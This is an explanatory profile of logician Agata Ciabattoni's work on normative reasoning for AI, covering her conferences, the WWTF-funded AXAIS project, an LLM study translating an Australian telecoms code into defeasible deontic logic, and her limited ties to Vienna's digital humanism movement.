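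Ciabattoni co-chaired LATD, a meeting on logics with degrees of truth, at the Vienna Summer of Logic in 2014. She also helped to select papers for IJCAR, a conference on automated reasoning held there. Veith had a larger role, as a driving force behind the Summer of Logic. VCLA calls it the largest conference in the history of logic, and the Austrian news weekly *Profil* marked it with a cover story on "the most important science on earth".

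### Meetings about norms

Her more recent conferences have mostly concerned obligations. In April 2023 she helped run a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre where computer scientists meet by invitation. She organised it with John Horty of the University of Maryland, Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen and Leon van der Torre of the University of Luxembourg. *Normative Reasoning for AI*, by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, describes the organisers' aim as finding good ways to state norms formally and build them into AI systems.

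One main topic was how to answer questions such as "Why must I wear a face mask?" Scientific explanations usually give causes, but an answer to this kind of question has to refer to rules, exceptions and penalties, and perhaps to why one rule outweighs another. For example, if someone else may go out at night and I may not, I want to know which rule treats us differently.

Louise Dennis of the University of Manchester used the British Highway Code to show how hard it is to write such rules down. Some of its rules are legal duties, while others are only advice. It includes an instruction to be considerate but doesn't define the word, so a machine would need to know what people normally regard as considerate. The code also permits things that most people would think wrong, such as driving at night without headlights in well-lit areas.

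Guido Governatori, a co-author of the Pac-Man paper, objected to the popular shortcut of expressing legal rules in temporal logic, which describes what happens over time. He argued that this either leaves out parts of what an obligation is or gives results that contradict the law. His objection is relevant to the restraining bolts that Ciabattoni worked on over the next two years, which also use temporal logic, though it is less serious for a merchant on a small map than for a machine that has to obey real laws.

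Jan Broersen of Utrecht University argued in a talk that ChatGPT, then less than five months old, could answer ethical questions but didn't use this knowledge to guide its own behaviour. Ciabattoni joined a working group on autonomous agents with Eiter, Governatori, Dennis and others.

Several of the seminar's participants, including van der Torre and Christian Strasser, soon had joint projects with her. Those two were later her partners in LoDEx.

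In August 2024 she co-chaired the programme committee of Advances in Modal Logic in Prague with David Gabelaia of the Razmadze Mathematical Institute. Modal logic deals with what is necessary or possible, and much of deontic logic builds on it. She then brought DEON, the main conference on deontic logic, to Vienna from July 1 to 3, 2025. She co-chaired it with Horty, who is also her partner in AXAIS, a project that began that year on how AI systems can acquire and explain norms. Van Berkel was among the organisers, and VCLA presented its student awards there on the day before the main programme.

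## What is her part in digital humanism, and what does she say about AI?

Ciabattoni's clearest link to digital humanism is AXAIS, the project she leads with Horty, because it is funded through a call for digital humanism research. The project studies how machines can take in written rules, and it has produced a first result. She has made few public comments on AI, and most concern the same problem of getting machines to follow norms.

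### The movement and its money

The Digital Humanism Initiative's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (May 2019) has 32 authors. Hannes Werthner, a computer scientist at TU Wien, is listed first, and the others include Moshe Vardi of Rice University and Helga Nowotny, a former president of the European Research Council. The manifesto opens with a warning from Tim Berners-Lee, the founder of the Web, that "the system is failing", then discusses monopolies, surveillance and extremism on social media. It calls for people to "shape technologies in accordance with human values and needs" instead of letting technologies shape people.

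Eleven principles follow. Some are political, such as the principles that regulators should act against tech monopolies and that laws should make algorithms fair and accountable. Others concern universities, where the authors want computer scientists to work with researchers in the social sciences and humanities. One principle directly about AI is that humans must continue to make any decision that could affect human rights, and that automated systems may only support them.

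Peter Knees and Julia Neidhardt, who also co-wrote the manifesto, have held a UNESCO Chair on Digital Humanism at TU Wien since 2023. The movement has run a lecture series since 2020 and a summer school since 2022. In 2026 four Vienna universities founded a Center for Digital Humanism with support from the city and the federal government, according to TU Wien Informatics' *Digital Humanism*.

The WWTF was involved from the start. Its managing director, Michael Stampfer, and his colleague Michael Strassnig helped write the manifesto, and in 2019 the fund published a study of who had a stake in the subject in Vienna. WWTF's *Digital Humanism* describes the three calls for proposals that followed. The first, in 2020, was for computer scientists working with researchers from the humanities and social sciences. The second, in 2022, helped Vienna's companies and research organisations build the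 movement's principles into their strategies. The third, in 2023, was again for research.

Three projects at TU Wien, including AXAIS, won a total of over €1.5 million in that last call, according to TU Wien Informatics' *WWTF Funding Firework!*. In the other two, Neidhardt is studying how digitisation affects the diversity of languages, and Jan Maly is studying which methods citizens prefer for deciding together how to spend a public budget.

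### Teaching machines the rulebook

AXAIS is short for "Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems". It runs from December 2024 to November 2028 and has €594,956 in funding, according to WWTF's *Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems*. Ciabattoni's partners are Horty, who contributes philosophy and legal reasoning, and Cristinel Mateis, an AI researcher at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology. The fund classes 50 percent of the project as artificial intelligence, 35 percent as mathematical logic, and 15 percent as legal theory and the philosophy of law.

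In the Pac-Man and merchant experiments, the researchers wrote the norms themselves, which is easy when there are only a few. A road traffic code, the example in the WWTF's German summary of the project, is much longer, and translating it by hand into a form a computer can reason with would take a lot of tedious work. A machine could learn norms from examples instead, but then nobody would know exactly what it had learned, and it would be hard to justify its decisions.

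The plan therefore starts by using large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to translate written norms into logical rules. The next step is to draw further norms from individual decisions, as lawyers do in common-law countries, where courts follow earlier rulings. Suppose a court clears a driver who crossed a solid white line to avoid hitting a child. The ruling implies that avoiding an injury outranks staying in lane, and a self-driving car could apply the same ranking when a cyclist falls in front of it. Finally, the system should be able to explain its actions. Since its norms are explicit rules, it could name the ones it applied and the ones they outweighed.

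The first result concerns the translation step. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, tested it on an Australian code that governs how telecoms companies deal with consumers. Elias Horner works at TU Wien, and the other two authors are Ciabattoni and Governatori. Their target language, defeasible deontic logic, is a deontic logic whose rules allow exceptions. Under one clause of the code, a company may close a complaint only if the customer agrees or if it has complied with certain other clauses. Two of the resulting rules are:

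- complaint(X) ⇒ [O] −closeComplaint(X)
- complaint(X), consentConsumer(X) ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)

[O] stands for an obligation, [P] for a permission and the minus sign for "not". The first rule obliges the company to keep a complaint open, and the second permits it to close one if the customer consents. To establish a conclusion, a program must find a rule that supports it and applies to the case. For every rule that supports the opposite conclusion, the program must then show either that the rule doesn't apply or that a stronger rule defeats it. A ranking determines which rules are stronger.

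The researchers used 22 passages on complaints, for which experts had written 52 rules by hand. They gave each language model step-by-step instructions and three worked examples. They also tried giving a model all the passages at once, fine-tuning it (training it further) on 44 other passages from the same expert translation, and splitting the job into two stages, terms first, then rules. The table shows some of the results. A rule counts as a match if its conditions and conclusion both mean the same as those in one of the experts' rules.

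| Model and method | Rules written | Matches | Share of its rules that match | Share of the experts' rules found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one passage at a time | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, one passage at a time | 47 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, all passages at once | 36 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1, two stages | 44 | 27 | 61% | 52% |

Fine-tuning worked best, but the results got worse after the first round. In all of these experiments the models correctly told obligations, permissions and prohibitions apart. An older system without language models, which Governatori helped build, found 67 percent of the experts' rules, and 59 percent of the rules it produced matched theirs. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, because the older study counted 36 expert rules in the same text instead of 52.

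The scores are too harsh in one respect. The code requires a company to explain its priorities to customers who are unhappy with the timetable or who ask for urgent treatment. The experts left out the second group, and the scoring penalized some models for including it.

It is also unclear how well a human would do. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same parts of Australian copyright law. Only about 3 percent of their rules agreed in meaning. After the coders settled on a common vocabulary, the figure rose to between 26 and 53 percent. Finding 69 percent of somebody else's rules looks good by comparison, though the texts were different and the fine-tuned model had been trained on the same experts' work.

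A computer still couldn't use the translated rules as they stood. The experts had one term for a complaint that the company can resolve within 15 days. The models produced several, such as "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days", which a computer treats as unrelated. They also handled cross-references badly. The clause that permits closing a complaint depends on compliance with other clauses. The models created suitable terms for this compliance but never used them when translating those other clauses, so the permission could never take effect. When the researchers supplied a list of earlier terms, the models reused them more often, but in the wrong places.

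The researchers also left out the ranking of rules, because their passages rarely needed one. A traffic code probably needs it far more often, since a police officer's signal overrides a traffic light and an ambulance may ignore both. The best models are now well ahead of those tested, so repeating the test with them would probably give higher scores. But a better model wouldn't settle which translation is correct. As the four researchers point out, every translation of a law into logic is an interpretation, and only a court can give an authoritative one.

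### What she has told the press

Ciabattoni's fullest public comments on AI ethics are in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article about TAIGER that the Austrian newspaper Kurier published in November 2023 and VCLA later translated.

Her first point is that learning by reward and punishment doesn't ensure that machines will always act ethically, though she grants that it lets them master complex and unfamiliar situations, much as people learn from experience. Her example is a chess robot that broke its opponent's finger. The story is striking but weak evidence, since nothing in the article connects the robot with reinforcement learning. Her own Pac-Man experiments support the point better.

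She therefore wants to combine learning with deontic logic, which she calls "the best of both worlds". She thinks this matters most, and is hardest, for machines that act without human supervision, such as self-driving cars and care robots. In 2023 she told *Kurier* that the combination can teach such agents "how to act correctly", which was optimistic because her published tests at the time were on Pac-Man.

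Third, she leaves the choice of norms to ethicists, lawyers, philosophers and practitioners. A machine may face legal, ethical and social norms that are ambiguous or contradict each other. She says TAIGER is meant to provide ways of putting them into practice, but "we refrain from making statements about which standards AI agents should ...".

This limit is sensible for a logician to set but hard to keep to. Before a machine can follow a norm such as the Highway Code's instruction to be considerate, somebody has to decide what the norm means, and in AXAIS the people building the system make at least some of these decisions. The project's mix of partners helps but doesn't remove the problem. Horty can catch mistakes about legal reasoning that a logician might miss.

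Her later public appearances have mostly been about her research. In July 2024 she gave an invited talk in Florence, *Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems*, at a workshop on computational law for autonomous cars, and in 2025 she and Neufeld explained their prize-winning paper for AIhub. She has made no known statement on how governments should regulate AI, or on wider risks such as humans losing control of it. VCLA invited Stuart Russell to discuss the risks of AI while she was its co-chair, but the invitation doesn't show that she shares his views.

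### Is she an advocate?

Ciabattoni shares some of the aims of digital humanism and has a grant from one of its programmes. But she has no known record of arguing for digital humanism in public, so the available evidence doesn't support calling her an advocate of it.

The grant is weak evidence of her convictions. The WWTF was already funding TAIGER, which has much the same purpose as AXAIS, through a call from the previous year that wasn't part of its digital humanism funding. Her research was therefore heading in this direction before it was labelled digital humanism. Her first two WWTF grants had also required partners from other fields.

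The shared aims are more substantial. The manifesto calls for accountable, transparent software and cooperation between disciplines, and AXAIS is an attempt at both. But Ciabattoni and her partners start from the norms a society already has and ask how a machine can follow them, whereas the manifesto also calls for new laws and less power for large companies. It also expresses more caution about leaving decisions to machines. This need not conflict with her work on unsupervised agents, since a car that stops at a red light is hardly deciding about anyone's rights. But a care robot might be, if it has to choose between a patient's privacy and safety.

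She is not one of the manifesto's 32 authors, eight of whom were at TU Wien. She may have signed it later. The Digital Humanism Initiative's *Supporters* gives a count of 1,269 people who have signed, but the movement displays only the ten latest names. TU Wien and its Faculty of Informatics have signed as institutions, but that doesn't commit everyone who works there.

Her name is also missing from the published signatories of two appeals about regulation. The Digital Humanism Initiative's *Public Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023) backed the law when some member states wanted to let the makers of powerful AI models regulate themselves. A later open letter urged the EU to enforce its digital laws in full. The Digital Humanism Initiative's *Digital Humanism presented the Open Letter on Wednesday 16 July 2025* (2025) reports that Erich Prem, president of the Association of Digital Humanism,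 presented it to a committee of the European Parliament. Stefan Woltran and Reinhard Pichler of TU Wien signed both appeals. A Tim Lyon at TU Dresden, presumably her former doctoral student, signed the second. But Szeider, Eiter and Bartocci, three of her closest colleagues, are on neither list. People don't sign letters for many reasons, including never having seen them, so her absence doesn't show that she disagrees.

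The biography that TU Wien Informatics published with the news of the AXAIS grant mentions several of Ciabattoni's formal roles, none of them in a digital humanism organisation. For example, she co-chairs the steering committee of the Society of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems and sits on that of Women in Logic, a forum that supports women in the field. The faculty's overview page on digital humanism mentions no role for her in the lecture series or the new centre. Her name appears there once, for the *Kurier* article, in a list of media coverage that includes Knees's name fourteen times.

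Ciabattoni's part in the Vienna Doctoral College on Digital Humanism is less clear. TU Wien, the University of Vienna and the Vienna University of Economics and Business started the college in October 2024 to train researchers across computer science, the social sciences and the humanities. It has €1,799,999 in funding until September 2029, according to WWTF's *Vienna Doctoral College on Digital Humanism*. Sophie Lecheler and Marta Sabou lead it for the two partner universities, and Knees was TU Wien's expert for the city's press release on the launch.

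Ciabattoni may have some part in digital humanism. TU Wien's repository lists the proceedings version of the Australian study, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2026), under several of the university's units, including LogiCS and "Digital Humanism". These two have the same kind of unit number, so "Digital Humanism" is probably the doctoral college. Of the paper's four authors, only Horner and Ciabattoni are at TU Wien, so the label presumably comes from one of them, but the entry doesn't show which.
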